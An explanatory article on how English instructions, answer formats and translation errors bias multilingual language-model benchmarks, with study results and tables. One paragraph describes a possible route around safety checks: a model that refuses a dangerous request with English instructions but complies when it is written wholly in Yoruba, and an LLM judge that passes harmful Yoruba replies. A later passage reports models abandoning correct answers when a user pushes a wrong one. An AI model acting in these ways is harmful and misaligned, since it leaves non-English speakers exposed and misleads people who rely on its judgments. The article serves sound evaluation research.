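# English prompts and Latin-script code in multilingual benchmarks for language models: how they bias results and how to correct for it

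## What a multilingual test item contains and where English enters it

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the model's replies. Multilingual benchmarks set the tasks in several languages so that people can compare how well a model works in, for example, Hindi and English. Many began as English tests. The benchmark MMMLU offers the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of an English test, MMLU, in 14 other languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, according to *MMMLU*, a documentation page for the testing toolkit EvalScope. The target language is the language in which a test is meant to measure a model's performance.

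Usually only part of a test is translated. Instructions, answer letters, names in computer code and marking rules often stay in English, and each can change the score.

### The parts of a multiple-choice item

A test item that asks in Hindi which gas plants take from the air for photosynthesis, a school question, has six parts. In a common arrangement, only one of them is in Hindi.

| Part | What it holds in this example | Language |
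|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing text that comes before the user's message) | "You are a knowledgeable assistant." | English |
| Instruction | "Answer the question below. Think step by step." | English |
| Content | पौधे प्रकाश संश्लेषण के लिए हवा से कौन-सी गैस लेते हैं? and four choices: ऑक्सीजन, कार्बन डाइऑक्साइड, नाइट्रोजन, हाइड्रोजन | Hindi |
| Answer labels | A, B, C, D | Latin letters |
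| Required response format | A last line that reads "ANSWER: B" | English |
| Scoring rule | A program searches the reply for "ANSWER:" and compares the next letter with the key | English |

The instruction language here is English and the content language is Hindi. The response language is mixed, since the model may reason in either language but must end its response in English. A prompt with English instructions around target-language content is a mixed prompt, while a native prompt would be entirely in Hindi.

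There are many ways to mix English and the source language in a prompt. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) divides a prompt into instruction, context (the material to work on), solved examples and output, and allows each to be in either language. That makes 16 versions of a prompt with examples and 8 of a prompt without them, so a reader told only that a model scored 70% in Hindi can't know which parts of the prompt were in Hindi.

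Published benchmarks resemble the constructed item. In AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in African languages, the prompt and the name of the school subject are always in English, while the question and choices are in the target language. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2024), in *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models*, listed what this prompt tests besides the exam question. The model has to follow English instructions, switch between languages in an unnatural way, and cope with a grammatical error in the English wording. For Amharic, it also has to switch scripts.

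Translating the instruction does not remove all the English. The Arabic sample that EvalScope prints opens with an Arabic instruction but still requires the last line to contain the English word "ANSWER" and one of the letters A to D.

Scoring rules can depend on English conventions even where programmers have tried to remove them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* (2025) recognises the word "answer" in many languages, including the Hindi उत्तर. It recognises option letters in Latin, Arabic and Bengali scripts, but none in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. If a model picks option B by replying "उत्तर: ख", using the second letter of the usual Hindi series, the program finds no option.

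A second language model, the LLM judge, often marks free-form answers. Its marking guide tends to be in English too, which is not necessarily a fault. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared English marking guides with translated ones on material that included Spanish and Basque. The English guides worked well enough, and often better than the translated ones.

### The parts of a coding item

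A coding item mixes languages more tightly. Here is a small one in Python:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    """दी गई सूची में सम संख्याओं की गिनती लौटाइए।"""

assert count_even([1, 2, 4]) == 2
```

The Hindi sentence is an instruction to count the even numbers in a list. The line above it is the function signature, which gives the function's name and parameters. The last line is a test, which runs the model's code and checks the result. `count_even` and `numbers` are identifiers, which are names that a programmer chose. The model has to keep the name `count_even` because the test calls it.

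The function name `count_even` is arbitrary in Python. Poelman and de Lhoneux point out that even a keyword such as `while` could be the Spanish `mientras` without changing what the program does. But a language model has learned from English text, and `count_even` is made of two English words, so a model that can't process Hindi could guess this task from the signature alone.

*BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 languages and includes 164 function-completion problems of this general type. It also includes a tool-use task, in which the model must pick a function and call it to satisfy a user's request. For this task, *BenchMAX* translates the 318 requests but leaves the function descriptions in English.

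In this area, "multilingual" can also refer to programming languages such as Python and Rust, rather than natural languages such as Hindi and English. SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software repair tasks, covers nine programming languages, and its developer, Kabir, deliberately chose projects whose primary human language is English. *Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight programming languages. Scores on either benchmark don't measure how well a model works for users who write in Hindi.

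### Resource level and script

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, however many people speak it. Researchers use the label loosely. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of computational linguistics papers and found the label attached to 1,073 languages, with a few hundred to over a billion speakers each. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the confusion to definitions based on four different things: social and political standing, human and digital resources, existing data and tools, and how much say speakers have in the technology.

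Massoud and Ahmadi's index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the availability of corpora, models, benchmarks and reference works. The scores correlate only moderately with number of speakers (rank correlation 0.456). Malay, with about 250 million speakers by their count, scores 24, largely because researchers file the relevant data under Indonesian. Only 210 of the 8,168 languages appear in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks behind the index.

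Script is a separate property. It is the writing system, and a non-Latin script is any system other than the Latin alphabet that English uses. Languages occur in all four combinations:

| | Latin script | Non-Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher-resource** | French, Indonesian | Japanese, Thai |
| **Lower-resource** | Swahili, Basque, Ilocano | Amharic, Lao, Burmese |

Japanese is the clearest example of a data-rich language in a non-Latin script. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes by available data, and Japanese is in the top class with only six others. Swahili has far less data but uses the Latin script, as English does.

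A language's class in the table depends on how the classes are defined. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, counts Thai as high-resource. Mondshine and colleagues classify languages by their share of the training text of GPT-3, an older model, and count both Thai and Hindi as low-resource. *INCLUDE* (Romanou and colleagues, 2024) rates Hindi as medium-resource.

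Amharic differs from English in both its script and the amount of training text available, so a poor Amharic score could come from scarce training text or from a script that models break into more and smaller pieces. Mixing English into an Amharic prompt also combines two scripts, whereas a prompt that mixes English and Swahili stays in the Latin alphabet.

### The cross-language gap

A parallel benchmark has the same items in every language, so results can be compared item by item. Not all multilingual benchmarks are parallel. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests instruction following in 14 Indian languages, has one translated set that is parallel with English and another with different prompts for each language. *IndicIFEval* warns against comparing scores from the second set with English scores or across languages. Translation alone does not guarantee parallel items either. Barth and Rehm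 (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, argue that comparability needs human checking because translation errors are more frequent in some languages than in others.

On parallel items, the cross-language gap for a target language L is the model's English score minus its score in L:

$$G_L = S_{en} - S_L$$

If a model gets 90% right in English and 84% in Hindi, the gap is 6 points. It has three possible ingredients:

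$$G_L = W_L + A_L + \varepsilon_L$$

W is real weakness, meaning that the model is worse at the tested ability in Hindi. A is the benchmark artefact, a systematic difference caused by how people built or scored the test. ε is sampling noise, which depends on which items happened to be in the test. A test run gives only the total of the three.

Noise is the easiest of the three to estimate. Suppose that, in the example, 10% of the items come out right only in English and 4% only in Hindi. With N items the standard error of the gap is then

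$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 + 0.04 - 0.06^2}{N}}$$

The grade-school mathematics test MGSM has 250 items per language, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points for a difference in scores. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 and 11 points. The standard error would be 3.0 points if the scores came from two unrelated samples of 250 items instead of parallel items. With MMMLU's 14,042 items, the standard error falls to 0.3 points.

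Adding items to a test reduces noise but not the distortion from an artefact, which can be far larger than the noise. On the tool-use task in *BenchMAX*, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 23.0% on requests straight from Google Translate and 44.3% on the version that native speakers had corrected. The 21-point difference came from the translation.

Some published gap figures depart from the simple formula. Huang and colleagues set every negative gap to zero before averaging over languages. This hides cases where a model does better in the target language, as Qwen2.5 did in Korean on science questions. It also inflates the average a little, because noise that pushes a gap below zero no longer offsets noise that pushes one up.

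### English can raise or lower the score

An English instruction may raise a low-resource language's score by sparing the model from reading part of the prompt in that language. A model can handle a short Hindi question and still struggle with a paragraph of Hindi instructions, particularly since developers have little instruction data outside English to train on. With the instructions in English, the Hindi score rises, the gap with English narrows, and the model looks better at Hindi than it is. Han and colleagues found that accuracy on reasoning tasks was equal or higher with English prompts than with native ones, but they also told the models to reason in English, so the language of the instructions may not fully explain the result.

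English in a prompt can also lower a model's score. In the photosynthesis example, the model has to read English, then Hindi, then produce an English last line. At each switch it may continue in the wrong language and lose the mark for a question it had solved. Models also sometimes do worse in English. In *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set in particular cultures, accuracy was 36.40% with English prompts, about 8 points lower than with the native originals. *CulturALL* suggests that translation may have removed cultural context. The English version translated the questions too, so this result doesn't show how English instructions affect performance on untranslated content.

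Both effects can occur in the same benchmark and partly cancel each other out, so a gap near zero does not show that the benchmark is free of artefacts.

Whether English in a test item distorts the result depends on the claim being tested. A bank whose chatbot has an English system prompt and serves customers in Hindi may learn more from a mixed prompt than from a native one. But if the claim is that a model understands Hindi, the English in the same prompt gives the model too much help. Poelman and de Lhoneux distinguish task performance from language understanding in this way, and they recommend native prompts, or natural mixtures of languages, for testing understanding.

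### What depends on the answer

People choosing a model often rely on one score per language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists scores on Global-MMLU, another translated version of MMLU, as percentages of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% in Hindi, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% in Yoruba. The scores exclude questions that safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, which make up as much as 1.7% of the total. Fable's largest gap from English in the table is 1.5%, so the treatment of missing answers could affect its scores as much as the language does.

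An older table from Anthropic lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at 52.7% in Yoruba. Much of the rise to 87.0% is probably real, but Anthropic changed both the model and the translated test, so it is unclear from the two figures how much each change contributed.

The same artefact can therefore explain much more of one model's score gap than another's. In Han and colleagues' mathematics results, Gemini-3.7-Flash falls from 99.2% in English to 96.4% in the low-resource languages, while the small open model Qwen2.5-7B falls from 93.2% to 36.2%. An artefact of two points would account for most of the first gap and hardly any of the second. Someone comparing leading models for Burmese users therefore has to consider how the test was built, while for someone considering a small, cheap model, the main problem is the model's poor performance in low-resource languages.

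Upward bias is the more worrying kind for safety. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared automatic evaluators' scores for parallel material in 23 languages, including safety items, and found higher scores in lower-resource languages. If the judge in a safety test scores Yoruba replies more leniently than English ones, harmful replies in Yoruba may pass. A mixed prompt could also make a model look safer than it is, since the model may refuse a dangerous request that comes with English instructions but comply when a user writes the whole message in Yoruba.

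## Choosing the language of the instructions

Before translating any items, the builder of a multilingual benchmark has to decide whether to write the instructions in English or the target language. The right choice depends on what people will use the score for.

Poelman and de Lhoneux distinguish task performance from language understanding and give English a different role in each. Someone who needs Turkish news sorted by topic can treat English as an interface for operating the model and judge it only by whether it works. But if someone uses the same task to test how well a model understands Turkish, English is a natural language like any other, and including it changes what the test measures.

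### The argument against mixed prompts

One of their examples is a test of MaLA-500, a model trained on text in more than 500 languages. Its developers had it sort sentences in 205 languages by topic, using the English template "The topic of the news {sentence} is {topic}" for all of them. A Turkish sentence is therefore placed inside an English one, and the model has to finish with an English word such as "entertainment", a mix that bilingual people rarely produce when they switch languages in conversation.

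AfriMMLU's prompt contains more English. Its grammatical error is a missing "that" in the opening, which describes the model as an "artificial intelligence model answers multiple-choice questions about" some subject. The software that produced the published results contained the same mistake. The labels "Question", "Choices" and "Answer" are also in English. All this adds difficulties unrelated to the exam question, but the English can also help the model. If the prompt names the subject as geography, for example, the model has a clue to the question's content before it processes any Amharic. Poelman and de Lhoneux call such help knowledge leakage from English.

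An older kind of text classifier outputs a category number, which is the same for every language. A prompted model has to write out the category, so if the categories are English words, a Turkish test also measures knowledge of some English vocabulary. Researchers have even used English instructions to test translation between German and Dutch, although a Dutch speaker would ask in Dutch what a German sentence means.

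### The case for English instructions

The usual defence of English instructions is that developers have little instruction data in most languages, so a model may fail a native prompt without being bad at the task. Poelman and de Lhoneux find this understandable, but think the remedy is better data and models, and that a test that works around the weakness hides it. They seem right about tests of understanding, since a Yoruba speaker who can't write English needs a model that follows instructions in Yoruba. Their argument is weaker when the aim is to find out why a model failed. If a model fails a Yoruba mathematics test with Yoruba instructions, switching only the instructions to English can show whether the trouble was the instructions or the mathematics.

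Many deployed systems also have English system prompts, and for good reasons. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, point out that English prompts keep the model's reasoning in English, where an English-speaking developer can check it. But a system prompt is only part of what the model reads. In a chatbot for Hindi speakers, the user's message says in Hindi what the user wants done. AfriMMLU's prompt puts the task itself in English, which matches only those products where the developer has written the task in advance, such as a button that summarises a page. (Systems that use tools have English tool descriptions on top of this.)

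A third defence of English instructions is that a bad translation adds an error of its own. Because the same instruction goes with every item, one clumsy phrase can affect the whole test. Apple had native speakers write hundreds of evaluation prompts in each supported language because its raters found translated prompts unnatural, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). This defence is weaker for a benchmark with one fixed template, because the builder needs only a few sentences per language, which is far less work than translating thousands of items.

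Native speakers may not agree on those sentences, though. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, had two native-speaker reviews of each of 36 short prompt templates in six African languages. The two reviews agreed on whether a template needed revision in 29 cases and gave identical wording in 23. They differed on grammatical agreement, natural word choice and how certain a phrase sounded. For Yoruba, the reviews agreed on only two of the six templates. Six templates are too few to say much about Yoruba, but the disagreement shows that one reviewer may not be enough.

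### Experiments that change the instructions and keep the items

On average, scores with English instructions differ only slightly from scores with native ones. A large, consistent gain from English instructions would make results from mixed and native prompts impossible to compare. In *P-MMEVAL*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested models on parallel items in ten languages, including Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, under three conditions: native instructions, English instructions, and English instructions with a few solved examples in the target language. The table shows averages over the open models they tested, from 0.5 billion parameters upwards. Scores are percentages, except for FLORES-200, which uses BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation.

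| Test | Native instructions | English instructions | English instructions and solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (exam questions) | 44.30 | 44.69 | 45.70 |
| MLogiQA (logic) | 42.27 | 41.96 | 44.88 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 62.13 | 64.17 | 63.28 |
| MHellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 52.03 | 53.37 | 59.07 |
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 54.49 | 55.31 | 64.08 |
| FLORES-200 (translation) | 30.00 | 24.31 | 29.18 |

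On the first five tests, English instructions never change the average by much more than two points, but they lower the translation score by nearly six. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the models always replying in English, though a score of 24 would be hard to reach if every reply had been in English. Solved examples in the target language recover most of the loss. They also add almost nine points on XNLI, mainly because the scoring program then finds an answer in more of the replies. Anyone worried about the language of the instructions should therefore first check that the scoring program can find the answers.

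All ten languages have more data than Amharic or Yoruba. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, covered 101 languages, including 36 with at most ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large public collection of web pages. They gave models pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical ending and checked whether the models assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence. They presented each sentence alone, after an English cue similar to "The following is a sentence in German", or after the same cue in the target language.

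Native cues beat English ones by about half a point, both for base models and for models trained to follow instructions. That is roughly the sampling error of a single average in the study. Chen and Jumelet stress that native cues bring out hidden grammatical knowledge in low-resource languages, but they measure the gain against no cue. Averaged over all the languages, an English cue gives about four fifths of the same gain. These cues also don't ask the model to do anything. When Chen and Jumelet asked outright, in English, which of two sentences was correct, base models averaged 70% accuracy, against 82% with no prompt. Llama 3 8B scored 55% on the explicit question, barely better than guessing, and 81% without it. Having to answer a question lowered that model's accuracy far more than any change in the language of the cue did.

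The language of the system prompt has a similarly small effect. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 system prompts assembled from components such as roles, emotional appeals and requests to reason step by step. Each prompt was tried in English and in the language of the question, which was English, Chinese, Spanish, French or Hindi. The three models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the questions covered academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement. With English system prompts, average accuracy was slightly lower and the models gave the same answer across languages slightly less often. Accuracy also varied slightly more from language to language, and this increase was statistically significant. English system prompts therefore slightly widened the measured gaps between languages, whereas the usual worry is that they hide them. These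 prompts set a manner or a role and mostly left the task to the question, so the result does not extend to a template like AfriMMLU's.

#### When the average hides a collapse

Gupta and colleagues found a larger difference, in favour of English. They tested six models on educational tasks in Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech, comparing English prompts with machine translations checked by people who knew the languages. The models averaged 71.6% with English prompts and 66.2% with translated prompts, excluding a tutoring task for which only the original prompts were available.

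That average misdescribes most of the models. In one task the model sees a student's wrong answer and picks the misconception behind it from four options. Averaging Gupta and colleagues' scores over the six languages gives:

| Model | English prompt | Translated prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.0 |
| Command-A | 92.4% | 90.9% | −1.5 |
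| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.3% | 87.5% | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.4% | 74.3% | −18.1 |
| Mistral Large | 92.6% | 70.0% | −22.6 |

Translating the prompts hardly changes the scores of four models. The other two do much worse, but only in some languages. Mistral, for example, drops from 89.7% to 35.5% in Telugu and from 94.5% to 41.0% in Czech, but stays at 94.2% in Ukrainian. It seems unlikely that Mistral understands Ukrainian instructions almost perfectly but Czech ones hardly at all. The cause may be more mundane, such as replies in a form that the scoring program did not expect, or a misleading phrase in the Czech prompt. The scores alone can't show the cause, but someone could probably find it by reading twenty of the failed replies.

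Results on the other tasks were less consistent. When models graded translations, translating the prompt raised Gemini's score in Telugu from 51.9% to 82.1% and Llama's in Hindi from 74.1% to 88.5%. When they chose feedback for a student, it lowered GPT-4o's score in Telugu from 45.2% to 13.9%. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model was favoring a particular wrong option. Gupta and colleagues saw models default to the feedback written for the correct answer, whatever the student had done. They conclude that developers should keep prompts in English, and the risk of such a large drop is a fair reason to do so with these models. But their data don't show that English has a general advantage of about five points.

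A fact-checking experiment also gave mixed results. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) had six open models judge, in 20 languages, whether an existing fact-check was relevant to a social media post. GPT-4.1 translated the instructions, and native or proficient speakers reviewed the translations. The score was macro F1, which gives relevant and irrelevant pairs equal weight even though only 16% of the pairs were relevant.

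With a bare question, native-language instructions usually did worse than English ones. The two Qwen3 models without extra reasoning lost 6.0 and 9.2 points, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.2. When a description of the task was added, native-language instructions did better by 2.0 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a gain of 10.9 for Gemma 3 27B. The extra explanation mostly helped, even though it gave the models more unfamiliar text to read. Letting the smaller Qwen3 model reason before answering also cut its loss on the bare question from 6.0 points to 2.5.

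### Translating the whole prompt into English

Some developers translate the whole prompt, including the question, into English before giving it to the model. This was common with older models, and much of the early evidence for "English prompts" is actually about this practice or about English test items.

In *Better to Ask in English* (Dey, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 scored 86.7% on XNLI in English, 71.5% in Hindi, 68.7% in Bangla and 65.1% in Urdu. Both the instructions and the sentences changed language, so the differences are ordinary cross-language gaps. They don't show that a Hindi speaker would do better by asking in English, because someone would first have to translate the speaker's text, possibly introducing errors.

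Mondshine and colleagues tested translation in 35 languages with models of the GPT-3.5 generation. They report that translating selected parts of the prompt beat both full translation and no translation in about 90% of languages. The comparison favors selective translation, because for each language they compared the best of 24 arrangements with two of the same 24, on the same 250 examples, and the best of the 24 cannot score lower than either of those two.

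The results for the separate parts of the prompt are more useful. In question answering, where the model copies an answer out of a passage, leaving the passage in its original language correlated with higher scores in all 11 languages (0.12 to 0.48). If the passage is translated into English, the model answers in English, and its answer must then be translated back and match the expected words. The language of the instruction had weaker effects on this task, mostly in favour of English. English instructions had a stronger advantage in summarisation, with correlations of 0.42 in Uzbek, 0.37 in Persian and 0.35 in Nepali, but almost zero in French.

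*CulturALL* reports a newer result in the opposite direction, an eight-point drop with English versions of its questions. The comparison used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and GPT-4o translated the questions. The template printed in *CulturALL* is in English, so the "native" prompts were apparently mixed too, and the comparison tests only the language of the content. *CulturALL* had already removed the questions that every tested model setting answered correctly in the original language, which probably made the drop smaller, if anything.

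A test with prompts fully translated into English measures the combined performance of a translator and a model working in English. Such a test is useful if a product will work that way, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles the target language.

### Varying instruction, content and response separately

Most of these experiments don't control the language in which the model reasons or replies. When the instructions switch to English, the model may switch too, so a change in the score could come from either switch. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, set the instruction, content and response languages independently. Their benchmark, MTM-Bench, covers all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese across these three roles.

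The benchmark has 30 basic items for each of three tasks. In the first, the model works out what a writer means when the wording suggests the opposite, as in irony. In the second, it finds the value that still holds after a series of corrections, such as the time of a meeting that has moved twice. In the third, it describes a change, such as a new room for a class, entirely in the response language. Each of the 90 items has 27 versions, so each model gets 2,430 prompts. Zhan and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B.

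A reply gets three marks, each either 0 or 1. SC is 1 if the meaning is right, LC is 1 if the reply is in the required language, and CC is 1 if it obeys the format, such as a limit of one sentence. Joint success is the product:

$$JS = SC \times LC \times CC$$

If the required language is Chinese and the model correctly replies "Room 327", SC is 1 but LC is 0 because "Room" is English, so joint success is 0. Models averaged 0.893, 0.905 and 0.880 on the three separate marks and 0.745 on joint success.

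| Which language differs from the other two | Example (instruction, content, response) | Right language (LC) | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish, Spanish, Spanish | 0.975 | 0.829 |
| Instruction | English, Spanish, Spanish | 0.939 | 0.795 |
| Content | English, Spanish, English | 0.913 | 0.746 |
| Response | English, English, Spanish | 0.860 | 0.694 |
| All three differ | English, Spanish, Chinese | 0.871 | 0.705 |

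Every row contains the three response languages equally often, so the differences between rows can't be due to one response language being harder than the others. Scores fall by 3.4 points when only the instruction is in a different language, and by 13.5 points when only the response is. They fall no further when all three languages are different.

A mixed prompt can belong to either of two rows. English instructions with Spanish content and a Spanish reply fall under "instruction", while the same prompt with an English reply falls under "content", where the average is five points lower. Many benchmarks don't say which language the reply should be in, so the model effectively chooses the row. (The rows also include combinations such as Chinese instructions with Spanish content, so they are only a guide to the cost of English instructions.)

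English had no special advantage as an instruction language. Averaged over all contents and responses, joint success was 0.744 with English instructions, 0.755 with Spanish and 0.737 with Chinese. English did have an advantage as a response language, with joint success of 0.819, compared with 0.711 for Spanish and 0.706 for Chinese. The range across response languages, 0.113, is about six times the range across instruction languages, 0.018, and it remained larger when the items were resampled.

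Part of the response penalty comes from strict marking. Zhan and colleagues re-marked 1,800 replies from the third task, where the instructions and content were in English, under a rule that allowed some leftover English words. The score for Spanish replies rose from 0.550 to 0.637, while the score for Chinese replies barely changed, from 0.525 to 0.527. The penalty also depends on how much the model has to write. In the final-value task, where most answers are times, numbers or names, Chinese replies scored 0.746 and English replies 0.743.

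The main limitation of MTM-Bench here is that it covers only English, Spanish and Chinese. All three have plenty of text and instruction data, so one would expect the instruction language to have a weak effect. The effect could be quite different for low-resource languages such as Amharic or Yoruba. The benchmark also has few basic items, and no native Spanish speaker wrote or checked the Spanish versions. The method would work for other languages. Even a smaller version, with English and one low-resource language in eight combinations, would show whether a model has trouble reading the instruction or writing the answer.

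### Why the results conflict

In several of these experiments, the effect of the instruction language varies more between models than between languages. In the fact-checking study, Gemma 3 27B did better with native-language instructions under all four prompting methods, while Qwen3 usually did worse with them on the same posts. Developers use different amounts of instruction data in each language and rarely publish the details, so nobody can predict from a model's size or general quality which instruction language will work better for it.

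The effect of English instructions depends on the task. They make models more likely to reply in English, which is harmless when the answer is a letter or a number but damaging when it is a translation. The metric can also affect which prompt language scores better. *Drivel-ology* (2025), a test of whether models can interpret apparent nonsense with a hidden point, compared English and Mandarin prompts. English prompts did better on multiple-choice questions and on written explanations scored by similarity to a reference text. Mandarin prompts had a smaller but consistent advantage on tasks closer to plain comprehension. *Drivel-ology* suggests that English prompts made the wording of the explanations more like the references, which would raise the score even if the models understood the hidden point no better.

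Native prompts are not reliably better for cultural content. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tests whether models can predict emotional reactions that differ between cultures, varied the prompt language and the dataset language separately for two models. English prompts did consistently better, and matching the prompt to the language of the data brought no reliable gain. *CulturALL* might suggest that native prompts always do better on questions about local life, but the two results are compatible, because English instructions around an untranslated text keep the cultural clues that translation may remove.

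The wording of a prompt also affects results, though many comparisons treat it as fixed. Awuni and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. When the user's message was in Twi, a language of Ghana, paraphrasing it lowered the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the wrong answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. Across three English phrasings, the effect of asserting the wrong answer rather than just mentioning it ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points. An experiment with one English prompt and one native prompt therefore compares two wordings as well as two languages, and the difference in wording could easily have the larger effect.

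Having native speakers write the instructions doesn't remove this problem. Dey and colleagues compared instructions written by native speakers with instructions machine-translated from other languages. GPT-4's scores with the two kinds were within about three points of each other in Hindi, Bangla and Urdu. In Urdu, Gemini Pro scored 49.8% with the native speaker's instructions and 57% to 59% with the translated ones. Gemini's safety filter also blocked some prompts, which may account for part of this gap. A particular model may respond poorly to an instruction even when a native speaker has made sure that it is correct and natural.

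### Which prompt to use

The choice then follows from the claim that the score has to support.

| What the score should show | Instructions | Content | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a model understands the target language | Target language, written or revised by native speakers | Target language | Target language |
| How a product with an English system prompt will serve speakers | The product's own system prompt in English, the user's request in the target language | Target language | Whatever the product requires |
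| Whether a model can do a task, such as mathematics, on material in the target language | English or target language, whichever works better for that model on separate trial items | Target language | A number or another neutral form where possible |
| How a product that translates first will perform | English | Machine translation into English | English, translated back if users will see it |
| How large the cross-language gap is | Both, reported separately | Parallel items | The same rule in every language |

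The first row includes mixtures of languages if speakers naturally write that way. For the third row, the trial items have to be separate from the test items, because choosing the better prompt by its test score raises that score by luck, as in the comparison of 24 arrangements. The language of instructions to an LLM judge is a separate question, because the judge is not the model under test.

Running both conditions is usually worth the cost even when the goal seems clear. The items stay the same, and the only new text is a short instruction in each language. For English itself the mixed and native prompts are identical, so the English score cancels out and the two gaps for a target language L differ only by the change in the target-language score:

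$$G_L^{native} - G_L^{mixed} = S_L^{mixed} - S_L^{native}$$

The language of the instructions can change results substantially, as Gupta and colleagues' misconception task shows. In Telugu, GPT-4o's gap is 2.4 points with English instructions and 3.4 with Telugu ones, so the choice makes little difference. Mistral's gap, however, rises from 5.3 points with English instructions to 59.5 with Telugu ones. The ranking also changes, with Mistral beating Command-A in Telugu by about four points under English instructions but losing to it by 42 under Telugu ones. If a benchmark ran only the English condition, a developer whose users write everything in Telugu would choose Mistral over Command-A.

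When the two conditions disagree by that much, the builder should try two or three more wordings in each language, add solved examples in the target language, and read a sample of the failed replies. If the difference disappears, it came from the prompt or the scoring. If it persists across several wordings that native speakers accept, and the replies show that the model misread the task, the model is worse at following instructions in that language, and its speakers need to see the native score.

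## Translating test items into low-resource languages

Builders of multilingual benchmarks often translate the test items from English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. With each language in each dataset counted separately, 56% were translated from English, 36% were written natively and 8% were partly adapted. Translated items let builders compare scores with English directly, but the test then partly measures translation quality.

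### Why translation is hardest where it is most needed

Languages with few tests of their own gain most from translated ones, but they usually also have little text for training translation systems and few translators who know subjects such as law or chemistry. In *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) set out to translate 112 MMLU questions into Latvian and Giriama, a Bantu language with about 700,000 speakers in Kenya. Translation systems repeatedly misidentified Giriama as Swahili, which made machine translation useless, so a single native speaker did the Giriama translation.

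Quality varies even among official languages of the European Union. EU20 is a set of five English tests that the translation service DeepL rendered into 20 of them. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, rated it with an automatic quality estimator that runs from 0 to 1. German, Danish and Swedish had typical scores of 0.87 to 0.88, Greek and Estonian about 0.77, and Latvian 0.75. (The estimator may itself work less well in smaller languages, so part of the difference could be its own error.)

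Missing technical terms cause a different problem. Suppose a biology question asks what osmosis is, and the target language has no settled word for it. If the translator writes "the movement of water through a membrane", the question contains its own answer, but if the translator keeps the English word, the item partly tests English. To build the *MMLU-ProX* benchmark, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the translating model add explanations only for concepts without a direct equivalent, which came up particularly in Wolof and Yoruba.

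Some languages also have several written forms. A translator into Kurdish has to choose between Kurmanji, usually written in Latin script, and Sorani, usually written in Arabic script, and the score then applies only to the form chosen. Reviewers can still disagree about wording within a single written form, as they did over the Yoruba templates in *AfriSyCo*.

### Changed meanings and wrong keys

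The most obvious harm comes from translation errors that make the answer key wrong. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from EU20 in which a model solved the English item but failed the translation. A Slovenian version of a school mathematics problem changed feet and cubic feet to metres and cubic metres, which invalidated the calculation. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. A French version of a moral question offered "Faux" (factually false) where the English had "Wrong". Human translators make such mistakes too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that one of them changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in the mathematics benchmark MGSM.

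To estimate how much translation errors lower accuracy, Thellmann and colleagues had four language models mark errors in 651 translated items and compared the marks with the answers of eight other models. After allowing for faults in the English original and for whether the model had solved the item in English, they found that accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on translations with at least one marked error. GPT-5.2, whose marks agreed best with those of professional translators, found an error in 63% of the translations, and accuracy on these was 6.8 points lower on average. This lowers accuracy over the whole test by about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points.

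This correlation may not be causal, since long or intricate questions may be hard both to translate and to answer. The average also mixes a few fatal errors with many harmless ones. The error count itself is uncertain, because GPT-5.2 found only 44% of the faulty passages that the professionals had marked.

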